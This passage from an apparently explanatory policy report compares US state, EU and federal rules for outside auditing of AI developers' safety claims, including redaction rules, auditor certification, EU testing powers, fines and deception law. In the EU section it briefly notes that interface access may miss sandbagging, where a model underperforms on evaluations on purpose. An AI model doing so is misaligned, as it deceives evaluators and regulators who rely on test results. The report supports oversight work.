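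Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years, so investigators could later compare the two. The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees responsible for managing these risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. This protection covers only employees, so it would probably not help an outside evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement.

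Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the high-revenue group.

### Laws about the auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws about the organisations that do the checking, according to CIO Dive. The first, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, says it sets up a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Organisations that want to assess AI models will have to show that they have the expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify them, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

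AB 1405, the other law, creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill in 2025 defined a "covered audit" as one required by another state law. Under that definition, the registry would regulate auditors without obliging anyone to hire them. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version that prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure of information. The conflict rule could help when evaluators also do other business with a developer. The confidentiality rule protects secrets, but it could also discourage auditors from publishing unfavourable findings unless their contracts give them the right to do so.

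Certifying auditors is useful even without a mandate, because a customer or insurer could require a report from a certified organisation. It would also make a later mandate easier to apply, since lawmakers could refer to a list of qualified auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, much like SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. How useful those audits are for checking security claims will depend on which records auditors can demand and how much of their findings the public can read.

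### The European Commission's power to test

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act. The Commission can also investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

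A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for one violation.

The Commission can choose whether to use its power to evaluate models. Companies must evaluate their systemic-risk models, but the Act allows them to do this themselves. The Act also does not require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations. Access through a programming interface may be too limited to detect sandbagging.

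The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter applies to systemic-risk models. Signatories commit, with exceptions, to having qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to the company's own tests.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. This exception makes sense for minor updates, but it could undermine the check for a more capable model. A model's safety depends partly on what it can do, and the company may be relying on its own tests to measure that.

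The commitment also lapses if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Good evaluators are scarce, so companies may often have a genuine need for this exception, but a company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offers poor terms. The AI Office could check for this by asking who applied and what the company offered them.

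Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined when it came out. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but can propose another way to comply.

### Penalties for misleading claims

General laws against deception also apply to AI companies, and they cover some claims that SB 53 does not. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the business meant to mislead them. A business must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

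In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the tool was 53% accurate on general text. A security company that advertised a 98% detection rate for its scanner but had similar test results could face the same kind of case. A claim about a model that is not for sale would be harder to challenge, because fewer customers rely on it. It also matters what a company discloses alongside a claim. Anthropic's figure of 181 Firefox exploits was incomplete on its own, but the company disclosed in its system card that almost all of them used the same two flaws.

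Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. In 2025, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when human workers did most of them. Under the main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, authorities generally have to show that the person made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, so an honest mistake about what a model can do would not be enough.

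Omissions are harder to punish. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, an omission is a violation only if it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that publishes only the best of 20 runs and presents it as typical could be liable. It probably would not be liable under this rule for never mentioning a test, even if the result would have alarmed investors.

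These laws work only after someone suspects a problem, and a case can take years. Their main advantage is that investigators and courts can order a company to hand over records it would never show an evaluator. The laws are less useful when a company understates what its model can do. Customers and investors may not lose money when a model is more dangerous than they thought, although other people might.

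### Compulsory or voluntary checks

The best argument for voluntary schemes is that nobody yet knows which checks a law should require. The AI Security Institute's narrow hacking tasks became too easy for the best models within a few months. If a law had made those tasks the official test, the results would now show very little about what the best models can do. The shortage of qualified auditors is another reason not to require audits of everyone at once.

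Cooperation may also produce better information. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that take part in the federal framework may work more closely with security agencies. They may also face more probing questions about their models and test results. A company that feared losing a licence would probably answer those questions as narrowly as it legally could.

Some critics also don't trust the government with more power over AI companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners under the order against companies in conflict with the administration. The concern has some basis. Tom's Hardware reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic sued. The Congressional Research Service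 also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

But these examples also weaken the case for relying on voluntary schemes, because officials put pressure on Anthropic without a licensing law. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could restrain officials more than leaving them to make informal requests that a company is afraid to refuse.

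Supporters of mandates can also cite the Congressional Research Service's warning that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. The AI Security Institute, for example, had no power to insist on testing Mythos 5.1 before its launch. A developer with a troubling result has the most reason to decline. Competition makes this worse, because a company that gives evaluators six weeks may lose sales to one that gives them six days. If every company had to allow the same time, careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

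A mandate also needs a penalty large enough to affect decisions. Suppose a developer has promised an outside evaluation in its SB 53 framework and considers skipping it. If the chance of a $1 million fine is 20%, the expected cost is $200,000, less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most basic grade of audit. Damage to its reputation might still deter the developer, but the fine alone would not. At the same 20% chance, the expected cost of the EU's maximum fine would be $60 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

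The arguments for flexibility are mostly about what the tests should cover, so lawmakers could let evaluators decide that and make a few other conditions compulsory. A law could require developers of the most capable models to give a qualified outsider a minimum period of access. It could also let the evaluator publish a statement of what it examined and what the company refused or removed from the report. Neither rule would require the government to approve a release. Evaluators would still be scarce, which is a reason to start with the few largest developers.

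One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The companies that signed the White House accord have accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress only codified those steps, outside audits would become compulsory, but they would cover the companies' controls, and the results would go to the companies' boards. Outsiders would still have no right to see the evidence behind a claim about what a model can do.
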